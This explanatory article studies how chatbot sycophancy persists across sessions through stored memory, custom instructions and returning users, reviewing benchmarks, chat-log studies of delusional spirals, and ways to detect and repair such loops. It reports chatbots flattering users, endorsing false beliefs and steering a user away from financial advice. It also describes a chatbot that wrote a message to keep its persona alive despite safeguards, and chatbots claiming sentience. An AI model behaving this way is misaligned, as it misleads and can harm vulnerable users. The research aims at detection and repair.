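# Detecting chatbot behaviour loops that span sessions through memory, custom instructions and returning users

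## How one chatbot conversation can affect the next

A cross-session loop is a feedback pattern between a chatbot and one user that spans several conversations. In one conversation the chatbot does something undesired, such as flattering the user or endorsing a false belief. What remains of that exchange in the product's memory or the user's mind makes the same behaviour more likely in the user's next chat. These loops became a more important practical concern when chatbots gained memory features. OpenAI announced a first test with a small share of its users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and according to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, Gemini, Claude and Copilot have since added similar features.

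Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) defines it as putting agreement with the user above accuracy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also counts flattery. This broader definition is more useful here because praise can mislead people about themselves without misstating anything else. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, distinguishes several forms of sycophancy that stored memories can trigger: the model agrees with a belief in memory, flatters an identity in memory, or defers to expertise the user once claimed.

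### What passes from one session to the next

A session is one conversation, from an empty chat window to the last message in it. The language model that writes the replies keeps nothing when a session ends, or even between two messages in the same session. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* says each request for text is "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants the model to continue a knock-knock joke has to send the opening lines again along with the newest one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for Claude. The developer sends the full history with each request and may even write the assistant's earlier lines by hand, which the model can't check because it has no copy of its own. Both companies can also store the history on their servers and resend it for the developer, but OpenAI still bills the earlier messages in a chain as input.

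An effect can therefore reach a later session only through that session's input. A carrier is anything that takes an effect from one session to a later one, and chatbots have three. Stored memory is text about the user that the product draws from conversations and adds to the input of later ones. OpenAI warned at the start that deleting a chat does not erase the memories taken from it. Custom instructions are text that the user writes in the settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that ChatGPT applies them to all chats until the user changes them. The third carrier is the returning user, because conversations change people. Someone who leaves a chat surer of an idea will word the next question in a way that reflects that, even with every memory feature switched off.

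OpenAI may use conversations and memories to train its models, but this would produce a new model for everyone rather than change one person's next session.

### One user, three sessions

Ruth, an invented user, keeps the books for a small shop and believes that its sales follow the phases of the moon. In the first session, she pastes in her evidence, eleven months of sales figures, and asks the chatbot what it thinks. It calls the idea a striking and original discovery. It does not mention that the lunar month and the monthly pay cycle are nearly the same length, so eleven months of data from one shop are hardly enough to tell their effects apart. After the chat, the memory feature holds a new line: "Ruth is a gifted analyst who discovered a lunar cycle in retail sales." This records the chatbot's compliment as a fact about her, without showing that the chatbot was its only source.

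Nine days later Ruth opens a new chat and asks for a letter to the local traders' association. The chatbot's input includes the saved line, and its draft presents the cycle as established and introduces her as an expert in sales forecasting. The memory feature saves that too. In the third session she asks whether she should pay for advice on her pension. Neither she nor the chatbot mentions the moon, but the chatbot answers that someone with her gift for numbers can manage without an adviser.

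Ruth's history is a cross-session loop if a behaviour in one session changed a carrier and the changed carrier made the behaviour more likely in a later session. Both conditions are causal claims, and both are given as true in the story above. Drift is a weaker, descriptive notion that means a change in a behaviour's rate or strength over one user's successive sessions. Anyone who could read Ruth's sessions in order would see drift, from praise for an idea to financial advice that rests on the praise, but this would not establish that a loop produced it.

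The chatbot's three replies also have somewhat different faults. It flatters Ruth in the first, endorses an untested claim in the second, and steers her away from outside help in the third. A behaviour cluster is a set of undesired behaviours that tend to appear in the same conversations, and tracking a cluster is often better than tracking any single behaviour. Sharma and colleagues describe real conversations in which the assistant validated persecution stories or grandiose spiritual claims in emphatically sycophantic language, combining flattery with the endorsement of a false belief. If we counted only compliments, Ruth's third session might seem the mildest of the three, although it is the one that could cost her money.

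Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a situation fairly close to hers in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. They ran sixteen models on two agent frameworks, programs that let a model use tools and keep notes for itself. In each of 1,600 tasks, a scripted user put a claim to the agent over five turns. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a fresh chat, so the claim could carry over only through the agent's notes. In one task, the user insisted that discarding belongings is never right. When asked in the next chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent recommended cataloguing every item. Follow-up answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. When the follow-up questions moved to a different domain, as Ruth's pension question does, the figures were 43.4% and 17.8%.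 In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

Follow-ups also failed less often when the agent had challenged the claim in the first chat (21.6%) than when it had complied (69.5%). The agents sorted the runs themselves by deciding what to accept and save, so some of the gap may reflect which claims were easy to accept. That probably does not explain all of it, since within the same task, runs with a saved claim still failed 28.4 percentage points more often. The larger limit for this report is that every task stops after the second chat. Mao and colleagues measured how a carrier affects the next session, but not whether that session adds to the carrier again, which would complete the loop.

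Plenty of carry-over between conversations involves no loop. Hindustan Times describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, who mentioned his separation to a chatbot so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. Afterwards it brought up the divorce when he asked about his schedule and when he complained about a bad day at work. This was tiresome, but the stored fact was true and came from him rather than from earlier misbehaviour by the chatbot.

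Bensal and colleagues tested the same distinction by varying how the assistant had responded to a user's mistaken view in the earlier conversation. On moral questions with Zep, a commercial memory system, later sycophancy was 24.8% after a supportive assistant and 15.7% after a critical one. With a rival system, Mem0, the figures were 43.7% and 42.1%. Under Mem0, then, the assistant's response made almost no direct difference. The user's claim went into memory and led to sycophancy either way, which is harmful but is not a loop in the sense used here. But when the user accepted the criticism and retracted the claim, the figure for Mem0 fell to 6.9%, so an assistant can evidently influence what is stored in memory by influencing what the user says.

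### Three patterns that resemble a loop

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to judge a new theory every week, and the chatbot flatters anyone who asks for such a judgment. Her sessions will show repeated flattery even though none of them has influenced another. This kind of repetition is probably common. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot and found their habits "overwhelmingly sticky", with large differences between more and less active users. A person who keeps asking the same kind of question will tend to get the same kind of answer, and distinguishing this from a loop is a separate statistical problem.

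A model can also behave badly with everyone. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A regular user's timeline from that week would show a sudden turn for the worse, but it would be a mistake to look for the cause in that user's earlier sessions. A model-wide fault begins and ends with a release, for new and regular users alike, whereas a loop depends on how far a particular user's history has run. The two can occur together, and OpenAI reported that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.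 In Mao and colleagues' experiment, an agent that had saved no note still sided with the claim about a third of the time, so attributing the full 68.1% to memory would overstate its effect.

The remaining case is escalation inside one long conversation. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier findings that once a model has yielded to a user's assertion, its agreement often persists over the following turns, and that added context can by itself raise sycophancy. The whole history, including the model's concessions, goes back into the input with each new message, which helps explain these findings. Starting a new chat clears that history, so unless a carrier has preserved something from it, the next session starts as a first session would. A user who keeps a single chat open for months can therefore experience months of escalation without any cross-session loop, and a loop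 can also run through sessions of only two messages each.

### Why scoring single conversations is not enough

Chatbot monitors usually score conversations one at a time, with a classifier or a second model as the judge. Such a monitor would probably flag Ruth's first session. It would have little reason to flag the third, in which the chatbot tells her she can handle her own pension, because the memory describes her as a gifted analyst. If that description were true, the advice might be defensible. Giving the monitor access to the stored line does not solve this, because the line does not show whether Ruth's employer or the chatbot first called her gifted. Mao and colleagues found that the agent's note omitted the source of the claim in 25.0% of runs.

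OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges the related problem that a later conversation can appear benign to a system that has no access to the earlier one. To address this, a specially trained model writes a "safety summary", a short note about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the announcement does not extend them to flattery or false beliefs.

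Totals over many conversations do not reveal loops either. If a monitor flags a thousand conversations out of a million, they could come from a thousand people with one bad session each or a hundred people with ten each. The rate is the same in both cases, but only the second could involve a loop across sessions. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. They argue that repeated episodes compound, which is plausible, but they could not show this with their data. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, the share with moderate or severe signs rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers leave the cause open and mention that the mix of users giving feedback may have shifted. A growing number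 of returning users caught in loops would also raise this share.

Detection therefore has to start by joining each person's sessions into a single timeline. The next step is to score every session on that timeline for the whole behaviour cluster, including sessions that look harmless alone. The third step is to compare these sessions with the same person's earlier ones, with those of other people who ask similar questions, and with those of everyone who used the same model in the same week. These comparisons help reveal mere repetition and model-wide faults. A pattern that remains after them only suggests a cause, so the last step is to test that cause by changing the carrier. In Ruth's case, that means asking the same model the pension question many times, because its answers vary, both with and without the line about her gift for analysis in the input.

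## How stored memory keeps a behaviour going

Stored memory is the easiest carrier to study because it is text that a researcher can read, edit or remove. A program extracts statements from a chat, compresses them into notes and stores them. When a later chat begins or a new question arrives, the product selects some of these notes and adds them to the prompt, the full text that the model receives. The notes may change the model's answer, and the program may then extract a new note from the changed answer.

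*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all but the last of these steps in three formulas. The memory is M = Extract(D), where D is the user's past conversations. For a new request q, the system fetches R(q) = Retrieve(q, M), and the model gives the answer y = G(q, R(q)). Completing the loop requires a fourth formula, M′ = Extract(D + (q, y)), which adds the new request and its answer to the conversations used to build the next version of the memory.

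How to repair a loop depends partly on whether the chatbot's answers are saved back to memory. If they aren't, a single bad note can still distort many later chats, but deleting it ends its influence. If they are, memory can accumulate copies of its claim, and deleting the original note may not be enough.

### What a note keeps and what it loses

Bensal and colleagues examined extraction with a benchmark called MIST. For each of 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas, two language models acted out a chat of up to four turns a side, in which the user held a mistaken view that pointed to a particular wrong answer. The researchers put these chats through the hosted services of three memory systems, Mem0, Zep and MemOS, and gave the notes to a model together with the original question. Their measure of sycophancy covers only questions that the model answers correctly without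 any context, so ignorance does not inflate it. It is the share of those questions on which the model switches to the wrong answer the user favoured.

In one of the chats, a busy mother thought it acceptable to put off changing a nappy as long as the baby wasn't upset. In her last message, she conceded a point about skin health but then returned to her own view. Mem0's note recorded her view as "a practical way to manage priorities" and left out the concession. With that note in the prompt, the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

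On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in on 1.6% of questions when it had the whole chat and on 40.2% when it had Mem0's notes instead. Kimi K2.5 went from 16.2% to 69.8%. The abstract's figure of "up to 40% higher" than with the chat understates the largest gap in the paper's results, which is 53.6 percentage points. The effects were much smaller on the science questions, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.5% to 4.3% with Mem0 and MiniMax 2.5 did slightly better with MemOS's notes than with the chat. A model may be more likely to mistake a belief for a preference it should respect when the belief is about how to behave than when it is about chemistry.

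Bensal and colleagues blame lossy extraction, but in their follow-up experiments, which text is lost seems to matter more than how much. When they replaced the notes with summaries of the chat, sycophancy on the moral questions averaged 57% of its level with notes, and it showed no consistent trend as the summaries became shorter. Presenting text as stored memories also increased sycophancy. On the moral questions, the original chat produced 12.6% sycophancy when pasted in as plain text and 21.4% when the prompt presented it as stored memories. Extracted notes under the same prompt produced 31.2%, so nearly half of the total rise came from the change of prompt alone.

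Xiang and colleagues wrote long dialogues in which a user mentions habits, preferences and half-remembered facts, then asked objective questions on which those remarks point to the wrong answer. Without any memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave sycophantic answers to 18.67% of the questions. The rate rose to 32.67% with the whole dialogue in the prompt, and ranged from 32.00% to 42.67% across seven memory systems. The full dialogue accounts for most of the increase, and extracting memories from it adds at most ten percentage points.

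The two results are probably compatible. The assistant in MIST's main experiments had instructions to correct the user kindly, so the full chat contained the correction as well as the mistake, while the notes often contained only the mistake. The dialogues in MemSyco-Bench are meant to plant a misleading cue and seem to contain no comparable correction that could be lost during extraction.

MIST's main result comes from a well-behaved assistant, so it shows only how the behaviour can start. Finding out how it keeps going requires looking at what a misbehaving assistant leaves in memory.

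Mao and colleagues offer the best evidence on this because their agents replied freely in the first chat and chose what to save. When an agent agreed to remember or apply the user's claim, it saved the claim in 68.6% of runs. The record omitted the claim's source in 53.5% of these compliant runs, about twice the rate over all runs. The user's phrasing also had a large effect, even though the underlying claims were the same. On Hermes-Agent, one of the two agent frameworks tested, agents saved 74% of claims presented as a signed note and 23% of those presented as an opinion. On OpenClaw, the other framework, they saved 77% of claims phrased as a procedure and 7% of opinions. A user who sounds official can therefore get a false belief into memory far more easily than one who offers it as an opinion.

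### Saved notes, past chats and "dreaming"

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three forms of memory that ChatGPT has used. Each leaves different evidence for anyone trying to detect a loop.

Saved notes are the simplest form of stored memory. ChatGPT writes them during a conversation, usually in response to a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip in July, and the user can search the list and delete entries. A detector can compare the list before and after a session and attribute any new note to that session. If it also has the transcript, it can check whether the user or the assistant first said what the note repeats. In Ruth's case, this would be enough to trace the words "gifted analyst" to a compliment.

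In 2025, OpenAI added a feature that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats without an explicit request. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025), who writes about language models, cites an investigation by Johann Rehberger which indicated that ChatGPT kept a long summary of the user's conversations, updated it often and inserted it into every new chat. Willison had assumed that it searched old conversations for relevant passages. He obtained a copy of his own summary by asking the model to print it. It had sections on the responses he preferred, the topics he had discussed, facts about him and details of his usage, including the share of his messages with "good interaction quality".

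Some of the carry-over was harmless, as when Willison asked ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and it added a sign with the name of his town. But it also spoiled an experiment to see whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken. He realised afterwards that the model could have learned his location from earlier chats.

The more interesting entry for loops credits him with "strong technical expertise in software development". This is presumably accurate, but its source is as unclear as the source of the line about Ruth. Many entries cover several months of chats, so a detector could not attribute such an entry to one session unless the company had kept dated versions of the summary. A user who asks the model to print the summary gets newly generated text, which may not match the stored text word for word.

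In June 2026 OpenAI rebuilt this system and called it "dreaming", a name it had already used internally for the 2025 version. A background process reads many conversations and builds a single memory state from them. It also updates old entries, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can open a summary page, correct or dismiss details and say which topics ChatGPT should raise.

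That page summarises the synthesised memories, so a user who inspects it does not see exactly what the model works with. When memories are revised, a false line may return in different words or merge with a true one, and comparing two versions will show changes that cannot be traced to a particular session. The most useful record would be the exact memory text that entered each session's prompt, stored with the transcript, but only the company can keep this.

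OpenAI evaluates the new system on whether ChatGPT recalls useful context, follows the user's preferences and takes account of the passage of time. The published evaluations do not cover cases in which ChatGPT should ignore a memory, or in which the memory is false. Taking better account of the passage of time would not help Ruth either, because it would not correct the statement that she is a gifted analyst.

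Dreaming could also carry out the write-back step. A chat shaped by memory becomes part of the history that the process uses to build the next memory state. If the process draws on the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, it could count praise that came from an old note as new support for that note. Three chats that all depend on one compliment would then look like three observations. OpenAI does not explain how the process treats the assistant's replies, so this remains a possibility.

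### How a note changes the answer

*PersistBench* tests only the later steps, leaving out extraction. Its researchers supplied the notes and put them all in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Each of the 200 sycophancy items pairs a neutral question with a set of notes, usually about ten, most of them irrelevant. In one item, the notes describe an author who believes the angles between planets in two people's birth charts determine whether they are compatible. The question is which signs of conflict a chapter about couples should explain, and models tended to answer with astrology. That item is open to dispute because, according to the notes, the author is also writing a book on the subject, and an editor might reasonably follow the book's premise.

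Across 18 models, the median failure rate on these items was 97.8%. This figure doesn't estimate how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search procedure that kept the combinations of notes and questions most likely to make models fail, and counted an item as failed if any one of three answers was sycophantic. GPT-5.2, the best performer, failed 36.0% of items on a single attempt and 59.0% over three. The automatic judge is another source of error, since across 50 cases it agreed with a human annotator 78% of the time on whether an answer failed.

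The content of the notes caused most of the failures in the benchmark, although models would have sided with the user on some questions anyway. On a sample of 50 items, failure rates fell from between 59% and 100% to between 6% and 42% when the researchers swapped each item's notes for notes from randomly chosen other items. With no notes, the failure rate averaged roughly 30% across five models. That figure may be too high, because the judge still saw the notes and could mistake a coincidental agreement for deference.

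Real systems usually have to choose which notes to insert, but better retrieval alone may not solve the problem. Xiang and colleagues separated errors in which the system failed to find the relevant memory from errors in which it found the memory and the model still answered wrongly. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the second kind made up 61% to 62% of the errors under Mem0 and two research systems, A-Mem and LightMem.

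Their tests of changed preferences show that replacing an old note works better than adding a correction next to it. A-Mem retrieved both the old and new preferences in 98.57% of cases, but Qwen3-8B then answered correctly only 24.06% of the time. With Mem0, the same model was correct in 53.06% of cases when it was given only the updated preference and in 26.38% when it was given both. Some of the errors are due to the weakness of a small model, since the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 73.35% with A-Mem.

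### How much of the circle the tests observe

None of the four tests covers the whole loop, because none measures whether the later answer is saved to memory. *PersistBench* also starts from notes written for the experiment, while in the other three a memory system or an agent writes the notes.

| Test | Earlier chat | Who writes the notes | Models that answer later | Return of the later answer to memory |
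|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PersistBench* | None | The experimenters, using language models | 18 | Not tested |
| MIST, by Bensal and colleagues | Two models acting as user and assistant | Mem0, MemOS or Zep | 5 | Not tested |
| PASB, by Mao and colleagues | Scripted user, freely replying agent | The agent | 16 | Not tested |
| MemSyco-Bench, by Xiang and colleagues | Simulated dialogue | Seven memory systems | 2 | Not tested |

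PASB, Mao and colleagues' benchmark, comes closest, because an agent's notes can result from its agreeing with a claim. The researchers compared the agent's files after the first chat with a clean copy, but counted a claim as saved only if the agent stored it during that chat. A second comparison after the follow-up chat would have shown whether the agent wrote the claim down again, perhaps in stronger terms. A third chat would have shown whether the new note made any difference.

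PASB's figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain, the average number of further affected sessions that one affected session directly causes. Multiplying the share of compliant runs in which the agent saved the claim (68.6%) by the rise in later failures within the same task (28.4 percentage points) gives about 0.19 extra affected sessions for each later chat on a related subject. After five such chats the total would be close to one, even if none of the answers were saved to memory. The estimate is probably too high for ordinary use, because the claim could matter to every follow-up question and because agents would have saved some of the claims without complying. It still suggests that the number of times a user returns to a subject matters as much as the strength of a single note.

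Newer models do better on this test. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Mao and colleagues argue that as models improve within the chat, the remaining risk moves into memory, because in the latest generation of four model families a saved claim makes failures 2.4 times as common, up from 1.6 times in the previous generation. That ratio rose mainly because failures without a saved claim became rarer. The gap between the failure rates with and without a saved claim narrowed from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points.

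### What the repairs cost in recall

The bluntest fix is to retrieve fewer stored notes. *PersistBench* tested this by admitting only notes whose similarity to the question, measured by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the two texts, exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut average sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it also effectively switched memory off, raising failures on questions that needed a stored fact from 20% to 97%.

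They also had a separate model pick the relevant notes. This reduced leakage of notes into unrelated subjects from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful notes from 19% to 27%, but left sycophancy almost unchanged. That makes sense, because a false belief about the subject of a question is relevant to it. A relevance filter can keep Ruth's moon theory out of a question about pensions, but it will probably let through the line about her gift for analysis.

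Instructions to be careful with memory had mixed results. An automated optimiser wrote the best prompt in *PersistBench*, which told the model never to treat a user's beliefs as fact. This prompt struck a better balance than blanket rules for or against using memory, but most of the improvement was in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three other models remained highly sycophantic.

Xiang and colleagues found that a warning about memory improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's handling of conflicts between memory and evidence by 31.6% when the model had the full dialogue. The same warning reduced its performance on tasks that call for personalisation by 13.0% to 21.0%. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average performance in all four set-ups they tested. A monitor that questions a suspicious answer in this way could make the model's answers worse.

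Repairs that change extraction seem to harm recall much less. Bensal and colleagues tried three on Mem0 and tested recall for each with 1,986 questions about long conversations. With the standard system, sycophancy on the moral dilemmas was 41.0% and recall accuracy was 73.6%. A warning in the prompt reduced sycophancy to 26.5% and recall slightly, to 72.6%. Including the assistant's messages in extraction reduced sycophancy to 20.3%, and replacing extraction with summaries of both sides of the chat reduced it to 12.8%. Recall rose slightly in both cases, to 75.2% and 75.7% respectively.

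The researchers acknowledge that neither of the two better methods is ready for use. They included the assistant's messages by relabelling them as the user's, so some notes attribute both the mistake and its correction to a user who "holds conflicting views". Their summaries also cannot reconcile new information with old, and would probably get worse as a history grew.

The researchers tested these repairs on chats in which the assistant had corrected the user. A more serious objection for loops is that a memory that retains the assistant's side will retain its flattery as well as its corrections. Zep's sensitivity to the assistant's stance already suggests this. A repair that protects users from their own misconceptions could therefore make misbehaviour more likely to carry over from one session to the next. Notes that record who made each claim would in principle avoid this trade-off. Bensal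 and colleagues recommend a version that separates the two speakers, but they have not tested it.

Using MiniMax-M3, Mao and colleagues tried to repair notes the agent had already written. When the user took the claim back in conversation, the failure rate on Hermes-Agent in follow-ups on the same subject fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. It fell to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, and an instruction to treat every note as unverified reduced it to 27.8%. In MIST, by contrast, a user's change of mind almost eliminated later sycophancy. Timing probably explains the difference. The MIST users changed their minds before extraction, so the system could record the new view, while in PASB the old claim was already stored.

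A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as editing the memory later. It reduced the share of runs that saved the claim from 22.8% to 14.2% and later failures from 35.3% to 29.3%, roughly the rate for runs that had saved nothing. Mao and colleagues did not measure how much any of these repairs reduced useful recall, so it is unclear how the repairs compare with the changes to Mem0.

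After two turns of requests to edit the notes, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the agents' files, although the failure rate had dropped below that of runs without a saved claim. A detector that searches memory for a known false statement would therefore have reported little improvement.

### What scripted users leave unproved

All four tests rely on invented users. Bensal and colleagues asked human raters how plausible their simulated chats were, and most raters found most of them at least partly realistic. At least one of four raters called the exchange "very realistic" for 82% of the moral chats but only 38% of the science chats, compared with 96% for a sample of real conversations. Realistic wording is also easier to achieve than realistic behaviour. The scripted users hold a false belief because the experiment requires one, and they state it repeatedly, so the tests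 cannot show how often real users do this, or how often a chatbot's flattery rather than a user's conviction ends up in a note.

Scripted users also ask the same later questions regardless of how memory changes the chatbot's replies, so the tests cannot distinguish between the ways real users might react. One user might notice an odd reference to an old conversation and delete the note, as Willison would have liked to do, or might never raise the subject again. Another might enjoy the praise and return for more, and then the memory and the user would reinforce each other.

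Another gap is that none of the four studies ran its chats through the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The results do apply to some software in use, since Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial services and the two agent frameworks are available to anyone. *PersistBench* imitated ChatGPT's system prompt, and its results changed little with prompts in the style of Claude and Gemini, but the experimenters supplied the notes in that prompt. A product that seldom saves a compliment would behave very differently from one that saves one every week, even if both used the same model. Tests on real users' histories, which a later section describes, deal with part of this problem.

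## How custom instructions and the returning user carry a behaviour forward

The user decides what goes into custom instructions, whereas software selects what stored memory keeps from a chat. A chatbot's behaviour usually reaches the instructions through the user, and a loop can close when something the chatbot wrote leads the user to edit them.

Suppose Ruth's accountant laughs at her idea about the lunar cycle, and the chatbot consoles her by saying that accountants often miss original patterns. She then adds to her custom instructions, "I am an experienced analyst. Skip the caveats." She wrote this herself, but might never have done so without the flattery. She could also ask the chatbot to draft the instructions and paste in the result, which describes her as a specialist in sales forecasting. Either way, the instructions carry the flattery into later chats, including chats about her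 pension.

Users do ask ChatGPT to write their custom instructions, but in the known examples they want to reduce sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 7.97% of discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions for this purpose, and some users had ChatGPT generate the prompts. One user had configured it to challenge faulty reasoning and correct factual errors gently. Such edits also affect later sessions, so a detector that only counted edits would confuse users escaping a loop with users entering one.

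Instructions can change how a model responds. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model accepted the user's framing in 71.59% of responses under a strongly sycophantic persona and 58.83% under a softer one. The rate at which it validated the user differed less. The model was already considerably sycophantic without a persona, so a line like Ruth's would probably strengthen an existing tendency. However, researchers wrote these personas, so the study did not test instructions that users had written in response to a chatbot's flattery.

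No study seems to have measured the full loop through custom instructions. That would require real users' instructions, the dates of their edits and the chats before and after each edit. The effect of instructions alone is also uncertain. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in several models, though not in GPT 5.1, but it acknowledges only a limited understanding of what each form of personalisation contributes.

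Custom instructions should be the easiest to trace of the ways a behaviour carries over between sessions, because each edit happens at a known time and the text stays fixed until the next one. If the company keeps a dated copy of each version, a detector can search the chats just before an edit for the new wording, then compare the sessions before and after it. An edit should also affect replies on many subjects at once, whereas a user's stronger belief in a theory should show mainly when they discuss subjects related to it.

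A before-and-after comparison can mislead because people edit their instructions for a reason. If Ruth became surer of herself on the day she added the line, her later chats would have changed even without the line. Rerunning those later requests with the old instructions would separate the two effects.

### Text that users carry by hand

Some users paste text from an old chat into a new one, which works like a custom instruction but needs no settings page. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 people's conversations, describes one such case. A participant who engaged in repeated sexual role-play with a chatbot asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the participant pasted it into several conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot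 claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

This is closer to a complete loop than anything in the memory benchmarks. The chatbot's output became the carrier and went into later sessions, and the user kept changing it as those sessions went on. But this is one case, known from a short summary, and nobody reran the later chats without the message to see whether the persona would have appeared anyway.

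Other participants tried to keep "their" chatbot alive. They devised rituals and coded messages to transfer its memory and to check between sessions that it was still the same chatbot. One used a special greeting as a kind of password. Deleting stored memories would not stop this, since the user can supply the missing text again. But a detector with access to the old transcripts can look for long passages from them in the first message of a new chat.

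### What the logs of 19 harmed users show

The full collection contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, with a median of 14 messages per conversation. Moore and colleagues developed 28 codes for it, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model apply them to every message. The labels were rough, since a majority of human raters rejected 116 of the model's 299 labels in a sample of 560 messages.

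All 19 logs came from people who reported psychological harm, or from their families, and many of them belonged to a support group. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion. Figures such as the 15.5% of user messages with delusional thinking therefore apply to severe cases and cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are. Without a comparison group of unharmed users, it is also hard to say which of the chatbots' behaviours were unusual.

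Most of the study's statistics concern events within one conversation. After a user expressed romantic interest, for example, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. A regression related each code to the logarithm of the number of messages left in the conversation, controlling for how far through the conversation the message came. Romantic interest from either side predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Claims of sentience and of grand significance also predicted longer conversations.

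The regression largely shows that romantic messages are more common in long chats, so it cannot establish that romantic talk keeps people chatting. For a given relative position, the number of remaining messages depends only on the chat's total length. A message halfway through a chat of 200 messages has 100 left, and one halfway through a chat of 20 has ten. Romance may prolong a conversation, or long conversations may give romance time to develop. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but neither would show that one session affects the next.

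The evidence across conversations is descriptive. The researchers' summaries describe changes over long periods. For example, one person began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. But the published analysis doesn't estimate whether a code appearing in one conversation makes the same code more likely in the next. Five of the 19 logs contain only one conversation, so they can't show change between conversations. The largest has 984 conversations over 583 days, which would be long enough to study drift in detail.

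Conversation lengths show no sign of steady escalation. Of the 14 people with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their recorded history. But length may be a poor measure of drift, since a user can move from one very long chat to many shorter ones while becoming more attached or more certain.

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such spirals. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive joint projects. Some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority or believe that it was alive, and some formed romantic attachments they had not sought. Several acted on these beliefs by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. Participants also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

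These accounts make it plausible that users carry attachment as well as belief from one session to the next. However, many of the same people took part in both the interview and chat-log studies, so the two sets of evidence are not fully independent. The interviewees were also recalling an experience they already understood as a spiral, so they may remember a smoother progression than there was.

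### How long the influence lasts

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to logs from 19 users in the same project. The model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier message that endorsed one raises the probability, and this effect then decays. The model has four pathways: chatbot to user, user to chatbot, and each of them to their own later messages.

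Removing the pathway from chatbot to user made the statistical model fit significantly worse, which counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo delusions their users would have voiced anyway. But this test shows prediction rather than causation, since something else, such as a bad week at work, could increase both the user's delusional messages and the chatbot's agreement. An experiment would settle the question, but the researchers thought it unethical to run one.

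The strongest influence overall was the chatbot's on itself. On average, it added 1.09 to the log-odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion, while the chatbot's influence on the user added 0.38 to the log-odds that a user message would. The chatbot's influence on itself probably depends on the chat history in the input, so a new chat should interrupt it unless stored memory or pasted text brings the earlier messages back.

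The user's own pathway survives a fresh chat, and the estimates may understate how long it lasts. A delusional message from the user lost half its influence on that user's later messages within 2.40 of them. At that rate, about 6% would remain after ten messages, and little would last until the next day. But the model also gives each person a fixed baseline, and a belief held for months would raise that baseline rather than appear as slow decay. The labels also record what people wrote, and people can stop mentioning a belief without giving it up.

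### Phrasing that settles early

Users also bring back habits of phrasing, and the evidence for this comes from a much larger and more ordinary group. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 139,535 sessions by 7,955 users of a free chatbot service between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the content of each session's first prompt, such as the email to be written, from its expression, such as "please" or "can you help me". They then measured how much each user's prompts resembled that user's earlier ones.

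Users' wording settled within three to five sessions, though not on a common style. By about the fifth session, the average user had two to four ways of making a request and rarely added another, but kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate of about two every three sessions. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, the trend towards more similar wording almost disappeared, which is good evidence that people's phrasing changes with experience before it settles. This fits Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that most Copilot users' habits change little.

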